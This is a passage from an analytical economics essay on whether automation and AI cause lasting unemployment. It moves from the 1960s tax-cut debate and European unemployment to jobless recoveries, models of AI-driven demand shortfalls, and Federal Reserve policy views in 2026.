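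The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, blamed unemployment on weak demand. It argued that as incomes rose in each recovery, tax revenue grew faster than government spending, which reduced purchasing power before the economy reached full employment. The Council wanted a large tax cut, which it said would bring unemployment down to 4%. It also supported retraining, but *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979) points out that the proposed tax cut was about 100 times the training budget.

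The Council had good evidence against the idea of a twist. Between 1957 and 1962, the unemployment rate of college graduates more than doubled, from 0.6% to 1.4%, while that of men with eight years of schooling or less rose by about half. If a shortage of educated workers had been holding the economy back, graduates should have found jobs more easily. Less-educated workers had lost ground since the war, but apparently mostly before 1957, when unemployment was still close to 4%.

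Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed with the Council. In a 1962 essay, which MIT Technology Review later excerpted as *52 Years Ago* (Solow, 2014), he wrote that automation would bring "problems of adjustment, not of catastrophe". He acknowledged that a worker could suddenly lose the value of a skill built up over a lifetime, and he wanted society to bear part of that loss.

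### What happened after the tax cut?

Unemployment was 5.4% when Congress passed the tax cut in early 1964. It fell to about 5% by the end of that year, 4.1% by the end of 1965 and 3.3% by early 1969. Robinson (1965), a reporter for the Detroit Free Press, reminded readers that automation was supposed to push unemployment to 10% that year. Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, so the prediction in *The Triple Revolution* was badly wrong.

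Congress had meanwhile set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, a group of business executives, union leaders and academics, to study the question. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on "passive public policy". Solow was a member, so the commission's agreement with him is not independent support.

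Their argument used the same arithmetic as the unemployment threshold. Output grew 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, just as the labour force began to grow faster. If output had grown 0.4 percentage points faster each year, with the same productivity growth, unemployment would not have risen. After 1960, output grew more than 4.5% a year and unemployment fell.

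But the commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by about 1.9%, with a small offset from shorter working hours. Output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment steady, and the country had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5% a year for long. The commission also described how displacement had affected particular places. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs in seven years, and many farm workers replaced by machines moved to cities and remained poor.

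Output per hour in the private economy grew by about 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965, compared with 2% in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. But much of the acceleration was in farming, and outside agriculture the rate rose only from 2% to 2.5%. The 1960s therefore show only that economic growth could absorb a moderately faster pace of automation, not any pace.

### Was it the tax cut or the Vietnam War?

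Killingsworth never accepted that events had proved him wrong. He argued that most of the fall in unemployment was not caused by the tax cut, and gave the following estimates of what had caused it.

| Cause | Reduction in the unemployment rate by 1969 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vietnam War: young men in the forces, or in college because of the draft | 0.9 |
| Growth of job and training programmes, and a decision to count their participants as employed | 0.5 |
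| Other changes to the definition of unemployment in 1967 | 0.2 |
| Everything else, including the tax cut | 0.5 |
| Total fall, from 5.4% to 3.3% | 2.1 |

Without the first three, he concluded, unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9%.

Killingsworth was right that it was careless to credit the tax cut with the whole fall in unemployment, but his own estimate doesn't fit the dates. Unemployment had already fallen to 4.1% by the end of 1965, when the 1967 definitions were not yet in use and the United States had fewer than 200,000 troops in Vietnam, compared with more than 500,000 three years later. His figure of 4.9% would mean that the draft and the job programmes had already taken 0.8 points off the rate by then, which seems unlikely.

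The war also created jobs, besides removing young men from the labour force. Killingsworth says that defence industries accounted for about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. He rightly treats this as evidence against the tax cut. But a government order for helicopters adds to demand just as a household's order for a car does, and such orders put large numbers of factory workers back to work. The war therefore weakens the case for tax cuts much more than the case that weak demand was the problem.

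Inflation is another way to judge the two sides. Consumer prices rose by less than 2% in 1965, even though unemployment had fallen almost to 4%, so the bottlenecks that Killingsworth expected had not appeared. By 1969 inflation was above 5%. An unemployment rate of 3.3% was probably too low to last, so the boom of the late 1960s does not show what growth could achieve permanently.

Killingsworth's best evidence was that the number of less-educated men in work fell between 1965 and 1969, despite the boom. Even this is hard to interpret, because the number of such men was shrinking anyway as older workers retired and better-educated ones replaced them. He also pointed out that unemployment rose again in the 1970s, averaging 5.7 million people, about twice the figure for 1969. But productivity growth slowed in that decade, and one would expect it to speed up if machines had been replacing workers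 faster.

A review of the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 raised a deeper objection. The reviewer argued that the commission had treated unemployment as a failure of fiscal policy almost by definition, and compared workers to horses. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910. The economy kept growing, but tractors and trucks could do the same work more cheaply, and no amount of deficit spending would have saved the horses' jobs. This is the strongest version of the sceptical claim, and nothing that happened in the 1960s refutes it, because the machines of that decade could do only a small part of what people could do.

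### Why did full employment not return to western Europe?

Europe did much worse. Unemployment in West Germany rose from about 1% in 1973 to nearly 5% in 1975 and over 9% in 1985. Output grew by more than a fifth over those twelve years, yet slightly fewer people had jobs in 1985 than in 1973.

Günter Friedrichs, a trade-union economist, had warned of something like this in 1962, when West Germany still had full employment. In *Technischer Fortschritt und Beschäftigung* ("Technical Progress and Employment") (Friedrichs, 1962), he calculated what would have happened if industrial output had not grown after 1956. West German industry needed 6.16 million production workers in 1960. With 1960 machinery, it could have produced its 1956 output with only 4.4 million, or 4.61 million after allowing for a shorter working week. The other 1.55 million would have had no work.

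Industrial employment rose by 8.7% between 1956 and 1960 because output rose by almost 30%. Friedrichs cited ten firms that grew from about 29,000 employees to 55,000 despite introducing new machinery. But he did not think governments could rely on growth targets alone, because people would not buy many more motorcycles, cigars or sacks of coal however much their incomes rose. He also wanted higher pay, shorter hours, retraining and some economic planning.

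The 1.55 million estimate is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that firms would have installed the same machines without sales growth, but much of the new equipment came with factories built to meet growing demand. Still, he is right that an economy with fast productivity growth loses jobs as soon as output stops growing.

In surveys in the mid-1980s, about half of the German public named rationalisation and automation as the main cause of unemployment, and 63% expected there to be fewer and fewer jobs. Wolfgang Klauder, who ran long-term forecasting at the federal employment agency's research institute, disagreed. In *Technischer Fortschritt und Beschäftigung* (1986), he blamed slumps, slow growth and a large increase in the number of people who wanted to work.

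The productivity figures support him. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per hour in western Europe grew by nearly 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by a little over 2% a year over the next 25 years. Europe had full employment in the first period but lost it in the second, when machines were raising productivity more slowly. If technology had been the main cause of the unemployment, one would expect unemployment to have been higher in the first period.

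Tight money is one of several other causes economists have proposed. Laurence Ball, in *Aggregate Demand and Long-Run Unemployment* (1999), compared how central banks responded to the recessions of the early 1980s. Where they cut interest rates quickly, as in the United States and Canada, most of the rise in unemployment was temporary. In much of Europe, they kept rates high to bring inflation down, and much of the rise lasted. This pattern fits the idea of hysteresis.

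Others blame wage-setting. Workers were used to large annual pay rises, and pay at first kept growing at roughly the old rate after oil prices had jumped and productivity growth had slowed, which made hiring less profitable. In much of Europe the labour share rose in the 1970s, whereas displacement by machines should have lowered it. It then fell in the 1980s, perhaps because firms had reacted to expensive labour by finding ways to use less of it.

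On that account, machines did replace people, but firms bought them because wages were high. Klauder quotes the economist Herbert Giersch, who argued that high wages and low interest rates lead firms to choose the "job killers" from the available technologies. This is probably partly right. But taken to its conclusion, the argument makes wages responsible for nearly all unemployment, whatever started it, and is then very hard to test.

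A third group of economists emphasised generous unemployment benefits and strict rules on dismissal, but many European countries already had such rules in the 1960s, when hardly anybody was unemployed. Olivier Blanchard and Justin Wolfers (2000) address this in *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment*, suggesting that similar shocks hit most countries but did more damage, for longer, where the rules made it harder or less worthwhile to return to work.

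Technology may have been one of those shocks. Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent (1998), in *The European Unemployment Dilemma*, built a model in which displaced workers lose more of their skills than they used to. If benefits depend on a worker's old wage, a steelworker whose skills are now worth half as much may be better off unemployed than working for the wage employers offer. The same benefits cause little unemployment in calmer times, when a displaced worker can find another job at similar pay.

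A related theory was that technology had reduced the demand for less-skilled workers everywhere, lowering their wages in the United States and putting them out of work in Europe, where wages were less flexible. David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux (1999) tested this by comparing the United States, Canada and France in the 1980s. Less-skilled workers' relative wages fell in the United States and barely changed in France. Yet their relative employment changed in much the same way in both countries, whereas under the theory it should have fallen more in France.

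The later fall in unemployment is the best reason to doubt that technology was decisive. Irish unemployment fell from over 15% in 1993 to about 4% in 2000, and Dutch unemployment had also fallen to a low level by then. German unemployment fell later, from about 11% in 2005 to just over 3% in 2019, although by then German factories used more robots per worker than those of almost any other country. All three countries had access to much the same technology throughout.

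Growth restored some employment even in the 1980s. West German employers added roughly three million jobs between 1983 and 1992, but unemployment was still about 6% at the end of that expansion, partly because the labour force had grown so much. Europe's experience shows that output can rise for decades without restoring full employment, but it provides little evidence that automation was the reason.

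### Jobless recoveries in the United States

Until the 1980s, American employers started hiring soon after a recession ended. After the next three recessions they were much slower.

| Recession ended | Unemployment peaked | Number of jobs passed its pre-recession peak |
|---|---|---|
| November 1982 | Late 1982, at 10.8% | Late 1983, after about 1 year |
| March 1991 | June 1992, at 7.8% | Early 1993, after about 2 years |
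| November 2001 | June 2003, at 6.3% | Early 2005, after just over 3 years |
| June 2009 | October 2009, at 10.0% | May 2014, after almost 5 years |

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu link this change to automation. They divided occupations into routine ones, such as assembly-line and clerical work, and non-routine ones, such as management or personal care. Machines and software are best at tasks that follow set rules, so routine occupations are the most exposed to automation. Jaimovich and Siu found that about nine-tenths of the job losses in routine occupations since the mid-1980s came during recessions or within twelve months of them.

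Routine jobs came back after earlier recessions but not after the last three, even though non-routine employment recovered much as it always had. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that if routine employment had rebounded as it did after the earlier recessions, total employment would have recovered promptly and there would have been no jobless recoveries.

Firms have reasons to wait for a recession to automate. A firm with a full order book loses sales if it stops to reorganise, and dismissing staff in good times is bad for morale. It has less to lose in a slump. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) found supporting evidence in online job advertisements. Employers raised their skill requirements more in cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit harder, and the higher requirements were still there years later. Firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more.

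But Jaimovich and Siu's calculation shows only which jobs failed to return, not why. Imports from China were destroying factory jobs in the 2000s, and the collapse of house building after 2007 put construction workers out of work, many of them in occupations that count as routine. Jaimovich and Siu report that manufacturing alone does not account for the pattern, but causes other than automation could still have contributed.

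Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) tested the technological explanation in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* Other rich countries were using the same machines and also losing middle-skill jobs, so if the explanation were right, their recoveries should have become jobless too. They examined 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries in 17 countries.

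Output recovered more slowly after the more recent recessions than before, but employment did not. Employment recovered no more slowly than before in industries with many routine tasks or more exposure to robots, and middle-skill jobs took no longer to return. Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. It could still have caused them in the United States, because firms there can dismiss workers more easily. Their data also end only two years after the financial crisis. Even so, anyone who blames technology for jobless recoveries in the United States now has to explain why it didn't cause them elsewhere.

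Slow output growth is a simpler explanation for much of the delay. American output grew by nearly 8% in the year after the 1982 recession, but by only about 2 to 3% in the first year after each of the next three. Growth of 2 to 3% is close to the rate needed to keep unemployment steady, so one would not expect unemployment to fall much. Ball, Leigh and Loungani argue in their work on Okun's law that employment behaved roughly as usual given how slowly output grew.

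These explanations are compatible. Automation can determine which jobs come back, while workers whose jobs do not return find other work sooner or later depending on the strength of the recovery.

### The long recovery of the 2010s

Several years after the financial crisis, employment among people aged 25 to 54 was still well below its pre-recession level. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argued in *Lack of Demand Is the Economy's Problem, Not Automation* that the missing jobs could return, although many people had concluded they were gone for good. It saw little reason to doubt that larger government deficits or smaller trade deficits would create more jobs. Like the Economic Policy Institute, it also took slow productivity growth as a sign that automation was not to blame.

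US unemployment fell from 10.0% in October 2009 to 3.5% in September 2019, the lowest rate in fifty years, and inflation stayed low. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job had dropped to about 75% after the 2008 financial crisis, but recovered to 80.6% by January 2020, a gain equivalent to roughly seven million people. Most of them cannot have been permanently unemployable, although many economists had feared they were.

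This is strong evidence that a long expansion can bring jobs to people whom employers had passed over for years. It is weaker evidence about automation, because output per hour grew by only about 1% a year in that decade, so economic growth of a little over 2% a year was enough to raise employment. The same growth would not have been enough in the 1960s, when productivity was growing two or three times as fast. In that respect, the 1960s are the better precedent for rapid automation.

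The recovery was also slow and incomplete. The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 took about ten years to return to its pre-crisis level, and even then it was below the 81.9% of April 2000. Employment among men in this age group had been declining for much longer. About one in twenty had no job in 1969, compared with about one in seven in 2019. The overall rate still rose over those fifty years because more women took paid work. Economic growth did not reverse the decline among men, and economists disagree about how much of it is due to lost factory jobs and how much to poor health, disability benefits or prison records.

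## Can automation itself cause a shortage of spending?

Employment recovered in the United States in the 1960s and the 2010s because spending kept growing for years. Some economists worry that automation could hold spending back. When a machine replaces a worker, income that used to be wages becomes profit. Workers spend most of what they earn, while the people who own firms are mostly rich and save much more of their income. If the new profits go unspent, firms can produce more but have fewer customers.

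Saving does not by itself reduce total spending. If an owner saves $1,000 and a firm borrows it to build a warehouse, a builder gets the money instead of a shopkeeper. A shortage arises only if people want to save more than firms want to invest at the current interest rate. The dispute is therefore about what happens to the owners' extra income.

### How a larger share for owners can shrink the economy

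Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from the task model. Machines do a share J of the tasks, so the owners of capital receive the same share of income and workers receive the rest. In their model, nine-tenths of households are workers, who spend everything they earn. The other tenth own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Wages are sticky, meaning they adjust too slowly to keep everyone in work. There is no foreign trade.

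Everything the economy produces goes to workers' consumption, owners' consumption or investment, which the owners pay for. So

output = (1 − J) × output + owners' spending

and therefore

J × output = owners' spending

The left-hand side is the owners' income, so owners as a group can earn only as much as they spend.

Now suppose AI raises J while the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) where it was. The owners' consumption depends on their wealth, which depends on the income their capital brings in. Investment depends on the same income, because firms buy machines only if they expect to sell what the machines make. At a given interest rate, there is just one level of capital income at which owners spend exactly what they receive, and it does not depend on J. So J × output has to end up where it began:

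new output / old output = old J / new J

In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, J rises from 40% to 43%. Output falls to 0.40/0.43, or 93% of its old level, even though the same automation raises potential output by 10%.

A step-by-step example shows why, although people in the model foresee all of this from the start. Suppose output is $100 and owners go on spending $40. Workers' pay drops from $60 to $57, so total spending falls to $97. Firms cut production to match, which lowers pay to about $55 and spending to about $95. The decline stops when spending reaches $93 and workers earn $53. Owners then have a larger share of total income, but they are no better off because they still receive $40.

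Machines cause the unemployment in this slump, but the unemployment is cyclical because more spending would bring the jobs back. The argument is consistent with growth creating jobs, but it gives a reason to doubt that growth will happen unaided.

### How many jobs would disappear?

Fornaro and Wolf report what happens to output and consumption but not to employment. The employment figure follows from their wage equation. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, which determines how much a worker's pay can buy:

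wage = a × (b / (r + δ))^(J / (1 − J))

Here a is a worker's productivity in any one task, and b is that of a unit of machinery. In the example, a is 0.5405 and b is 0.2398. The real interest rate, r, is 5.5%, and the share of machinery that wears out each year, δ, is 15%. When J rises from 40% to 43%, the wage rises by 1.4% but the wage bill falls by 11.6%, so employment must fall by about 13%.

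| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93.0 | −7.0% |
| Workers' pay and consumption | 60 | 53.0 | −11.6% |
| Owners' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Investment | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Average real wage (index) | 100 | 101.4 | +1.4% |
| Employment (index) | 100 | 87.2 | −12.8% |
| Output per worker (index) | 100 | 106.7 | +6.7% |

Pay cuts would not help these workers find jobs. In the model, prices fall in proportion to wages, so pay buys the same amount and firms have no more customers than before. Lower wages would help only if they led the central bank to reduce the real interest rate.

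Fornaro and Wolf call their calibration "highly speculative". In it, the labour share falls from 60% to 57% as income shifts from wages to profits, and most of the shift takes place within about three years. At the pace that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for the United States after 1987, the same fall would take about 15 years.

The assumption about interest rates matters even more. A central bank would be very unlikely to leave the real interest rate unchanged if one job in eight disappeared. If it kept everyone employed, the same automation would eventually raise output by 10%. Fornaro and Wolf chose an unchanged interest rate as a benchmark, to show what automation does when policy does not respond. They stress that they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome.

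US unemployment was very low by 2019, despite decades of displacement, which also suggests that the gap can close. But interest rates had been very low for most of the previous ten years. One possible explanation, based on the model, is that a lower interest rate is needed to keep everyone employed when less income goes to workers. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Sophia Cho and John Williams that found such a link between the labour share and the natural interest rate, the real rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation. Many other things were pushing interest rates down in those years, so the low rates are only weak support for the model.

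### Why would firms undermine their own customers?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms would keep replacing workers even if they foresaw that layoffs would reduce everyone's sales, because each firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only part of the lost demand.

Their model has an industry of identical firms. Take seven firms that pay $1,000 a week for each worker, when AI could do the same work for $300. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so $700 is gone for good. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $350 a week in sales. The firm that dismissed the worker loses a seventh of that, $50, and its rivals lose the other $300. (These proportions are the ones Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for illustration.)

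The easiest tasks to automate come first. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into one more task rises steadily from nothing to $1,000 a week as a firm goes from automating no tasks to automating all of them. A firm acting alone compares this cost with its saving of $700 minus its own $50 loss in sales, and stops at 65% of tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full $350 and stop at 35%. In general,

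excess automation = L × (1 − 1/N) / k

where L is the demand lost per replaced worker, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss. The more competitors there are, the larger the excess.

The table shows weekly profits per original job, compared with no automation at all.

| | Profit of one firm | Profit of each of the other six |
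|---|---|---|
| All seven stop at 35% | +$61 | +$61 |
| One goes to 65%, the others stop at 35% | +$106 | +$46 |
| One stops at 35%, the others go to 65% | −$29 | +$31 |
| All seven go to 65% | +$16 | +$16 |

Each firm earns more by raising automation to 65%, whatever the others do. All seven firms therefore do so and earn $16 per job, when they could have earned $61. Workers lose too, since their average income per original job is $545 instead of $755.

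A promise to stop at 35% would not hold, because every firm would gain by breaking it. Even a binding agreement would need all seven firms to join. If only five signed, they would settle on 45%, because they would ignore the losses of the other two. Firms also cannot easily observe how much of a rival's work AI does. By the time they found out, the rival would already have bought the software and dismissed the staff, so retaliation would come too late.

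### Would a tax on automation help?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, which is $300 a week in the example. Lost sales of $50 and the $300 tax then reduce a firm's $700 saving, so it chooses to stop automating at 35%. If the government returned the revenue to firms as a fixed sum, they would make the full $61 per job. The government could also spend the revenue on retraining. Workers who found better jobs would keep buying, so the tax could fall over time.

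The other policies they examine do not fully correct the firm's calculation. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whether a firm automates 35% or 65% of its tasks, so the more profitable choice stays more profitable. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, raises sales by the same amount however much firms automate. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits reduce excess automation, but neither normally eliminates it.

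The claim that "only" a tax would work is too strong even within the model, because a legal limit of 35% would have the same effect. The problem disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

Much therefore depends on how much of their lost pay displaced workers recover. If they recovered 80% instead of 30%, firms would automate about 69% of tasks, compared with the 60% that would be best for them as a group, and the tax would be $86 instead of $300. About two-thirds of recently displaced Americans were back at work by January 2026, so a 30% recovery rate is pessimistic for present conditions, though it might not be in a very fast wave of automation.

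A deeper problem with the model is that the seven firms always sell the same total quantity, so when spending falls, the price falls but output does not. The firms' remaining customers pay less, and they gain as much as the firms lose in revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in money and leave out this gain, which makes their conclusion that everyone loses much less secure. They concede a similar point about more productive AI, where they say their measure understates what people can buy.

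The paper also leaves out the central bank. If the bank cut interest rates until total spending had recovered, spending by other customers would replace the $350 of lost demand, though not necessarily in the same industry. The paper therefore explains why firms would not prevent a slump more convincingly than it shows that one is coming. An automation tax would also discourage machines that make everybody richer, so a government would want good evidence of a lasting shortage of demand before introducing the tax.

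Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a test of their theory. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be hard to explain without their theory. They would expect to see this first in industries with many competitors and capable AI, such as customer support. They wrote in early 2026 that displacement had not yet reached the necessary scale.

### What could fill the gap?

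In Fornaro and Wolf's example, owners spend 40% of the original output. Once their share of income rises to 43%, they would have to spend 43% of the original output to keep production from falling, and about 47% to employ everyone at the new, higher level of potential output. Investment is the most obvious source of the extra spending. Fornaro and Wolf acknowledge that if AI raised long-run growth, firms would invest more and owners would consume more, so demand might even rise.

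So far, AI seems to be raising demand. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. This extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because about three-quarters of it went on imports.

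Rising share prices added about as much again, because people spend more when their shares gain value. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman warns that this estimate comes from one model. The estimate accounts for higher interest rates, which reduce other spending. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) likewise describes weaker housing investment as offsetting some of the boom in data centres.

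This is good evidence that AI was not yet causing a shortage of spending, but an investment boom of the present size would not be enough on its own if income shifted to owners as quickly as in Fornaro and Wolf's example. Owners there would need to spend an extra 3% of GDP to keep output steady and 7% to reach full employment.

Spending out of wealth is also a weak and unreliable substitute for spending out of wages. Fornaro and Wolf assume that owners spend an extra cent a year for each extra dollar of wealth. At that rate, a $10 trillion rise in share values would add $100 billion a year to spending, about 0.3% of US GDP. That extra spending could also disappear quickly. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, project that American consumption would fall substantially if share prices dropped by 25 to 50%.

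A country can also sell abroad what its own workers can no longer afford. Exports could protect a small economy from the slump in the model, but this cannot work for all countries at once, because one country's exports are another's imports. Similarly, imports weaken the effect of the data centre boom in the United States, but they create demand in the countries that make the chips and servers.

In September 2026, Fed Governor Cook was concerned about too much spending rather than too little. She had supported an interest rate increase that month. Inflation was 3.4% in August, against a target of 2% (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*). In a speech in Oakland, she argued that AI was adding to inflation for now (*Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy*, 2026). She expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within a few years,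 but too late to offset the pressure in 2026 (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). She saw little evidence of widespread disruption to jobs.

The Hong Kong Economic Journal gives more of her reasoning in *聯儲局丨庫克:AI帶來生產力提升不足以抵消短期通脹壓力* ("Cook: AI productivity gains not enough to offset short-term inflation pressure"). Data centres were competing with the rest of the economy for energy and construction workers, and gains in AI shares were encouraging people to spend. Companies had so far spent only a small part of the $2 trillion they had committed.

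These remarks are evidence against a shortage of spending in 2026, but one could still come later. Firms build data centres before the AI that runs in them can replace many workers, so the extra investment comes before any loss of wages. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, when the central bank maintains full employment, investment likewise leads the boom and then subsides, and weak consumption by workers becomes the problem.

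Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI share prices were lost, US growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That would be far from a recession. But if it happened just as AI began to replace workers on a large scale, the economy would lose investment and wages at the same time.

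## Can monetary and fiscal policy bring the jobs back?

When customers stop buying, a government can encourage them to spend again. The central bank can cut interest rates, which makes mortgages, car loans and business loans cheaper, so households and firms borrow and spend more. The legislature can cut taxes or have the government buy more. Each purchase becomes somebody's income, and that person spends part of it. Economists call the total rise in output per dollar of stimulus the multiplier.

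In the earlier example of a $10 trillion economy, spending fell to $9.5 trillion and 5 million people lost their jobs. With a multiplier of 2, the government could close the gap by spending an extra $250 billion, or $50,000 per job. Prices wouldn't have to rise much, because employers have idle plants and can take people back at the old wage.

The American recoveries of the 1960s and 2010s are good evidence that monetary and fiscal policy can bring jobs back. But it works only if employers want to rehire workers once sales recover, and they may not if machines have taken over those workers' tasks.

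### Doubts at the Federal Reserve

Cook's February 2026 warning about rate cuts applies to an economy where AI displaces workers while spending is already strong. Firms there already have enough customers, so lower interest rates would lead them to compete for scarce inputs such as chips, electricity and certain skills, and prices would rise. Cook thinks education and workforce policy may suit the problem better, because governments can aim it at the people affected.

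Barr said that monetary policy cannot cure structural unemployment. A week later, he said he expected AI to push interest rates up, because firms will want to borrow for data centres and households that expect higher pay may save less. He had already raised his estimate of the natural interest rate slightly because of faster productivity growth, and he concluded that the AI boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

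Officials may be unable to tell structural from cyclical unemployment at the time, so they can mistake either one for the other. If a central bank treats structural unemployment as cyclical, it gets inflation, which it can see in the statistics and reverse, though often painfully. If it treats cyclical unemployment as structural, it leaves people out of work for years. Some of them give up looking, and officials may then take the low participation as evidence that the unemployment was structural all along.

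This is a reason to try lower rates when unemployment is rising and inflation is near its target. Those conditions did not both hold in late 2026, when unemployment was about 4% and consumer prices had risen by 3.7% in the year to September, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026).

### Full employment at the price of inflation

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation causes a slump if the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged. If the central bank instead sets whatever rate keeps everyone employed, output booms, but workers are worse off for years before they are better off.

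AI lets machines take over more tasks immediately, but firms need years to build enough machines to get the full gain in output. At full employment, the real wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. In the first year of the example, the labour share falls from 60% to 58.5%, a drop of 2.5%, while output per worker rises by only about 0.4%. The real wage therefore has to fall by about 2.2% for employers to keep everyone. Since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, the fall has to come through higher prices.

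The table shows the path that follows from Fornaro and Wolf's equations and example figures when the central bank maintains full employment.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 58.5% | 57.4% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Output (index) | 100 | 100.4 | 101.5 | 105.1 | 110.0 |
| Real wage (index) | 100 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 104.5 |
| Inflation, relative to target | 0 | +2.2% | +0.1% | −0.4% | 0 |
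| Natural interest rate | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

If the central bank accepts some extra inflation, everyone keeps a job, but real pay takes about ten years to recover. Employment would fall by about 4% in the first year if the bank refused to accept any. Fornaro and Wolf warn that central banks could face fast productivity growth, a weak labour market and high inflation at the same time.

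The amount of inflation depends on the technology. A machine that saves a lot of money raises output enough to support the old wage. So-so automation saves too little to do this, which makes it the kind most likely to force a choice between jobs and stable prices.

The inflation of 2026 is not evidence for this mechanism. It came partly from expensive oil after the Iran war began, and partly from demand for chips, power and copper to build data centres. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. In the model, prices rise because machines have reduced demand for labour, but the overall employment figures showed little sign of that.

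### What if interest rates reach zero?

In the table, the natural interest rate rises during the investment boom. It later falls below its starting point because workers receive a smaller share of income and spend less.

The 4.7% rate is the return on machinery, and investors accept much less on safe bonds. Fornaro and Wolf assume a gap of five percentage points at the start. The central bank's rate would then have to fall from 0.5% to about −0.4%. Central banks cannot cut far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. In the version of the model with a floor at zero, the economy gets stuck in a liquidity trap. By the same equations, output would settle about 2% above its original level instead of 10%, with about 6% fewer people in work.

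That loss is implausibly large for an interest rate less than half a point too high, because spending in the model is extremely sensitive to interest rates over the long run. Fornaro and Wolf also simplify by applying the floor to the real rate. With 2% inflation, a bank rate of zero is a real rate of −2%, which would be more than low enough in their example.

The Fed also had substantial room to cut rates in late 2026. On September 16 it raised its target range to 3.75–4%, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026). But it cut rates by five points or more in each of the slumps of 2001 and 2007–2009, so a deep recession could use up that room even without any effect from AI.

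### Paying part of the wage

Fornaro and Wolf mainly propose an employment subsidy, in which the government pays part of every employer's wage bill. A cut in payroll taxes has the same effect. Both make hiring cheaper for firms without cutting workers' pay, so prices do not have to rise to keep people employed. Workers also have more to spend than they otherwise would.

In the first year of the example, a subsidy of about 2.2% of wages would cover the gap between the old real wage and the wage firms are willing to pay, so employment and prices could stay where they were. The subsidy would cost about 1.3% of GDP, or roughly $400 billion a year in the United States.

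In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, a constant subsidy reduces inflation in the early years and softens the later slump. But while the economy is at full employment, the subsidy also lowers investment, because workers consume more and the central bank raises interest rates in response. In a liquidity trap, it raises investment instead, because firms with more customers have more reason to expand. A subsidy that is too generous early on could therefore delay the productivity gains that eventually raise wages.

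The subsidy's effect also depends on who pays for it. In the model, the owners of capital pay through a tax that does not depend on what they earn or invest. A real tax on capital might discourage investment. If the government raised sales taxes instead, workers would pay for much of their own subsidy, and spending would rise less.

Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to change any firm's decision to automate, but a larger one could. In the earlier example of a shirt inspector who earns $30 an hour, the camera system cost the equivalent of $27 an hour, so a wage subsidy of just over 10% would save the job. Society would lose little, since the camera would have saved only $3 an hour. But if the camera's cost fell to $12 an hour, the government would have to pay more than 60% of the wage to prevent a change that would make shirts much cheaper. Subsidies are therefore a reasonable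 way to protect jobs from so-so automation, but a very expensive way to protect them from machines that do the work far more cheaply.

### Does AI leave room for lower interest rates?

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, has been more hopeful than Cook or Barr. Before he took the post, he argued that AI could do much to lower inflation (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If pay and output per hour both rise by 4%, the labour cost of each product stays the same and firms need not raise prices. The economy could then grow faster, and the Fed could keep interest rates lower than it otherwise would.

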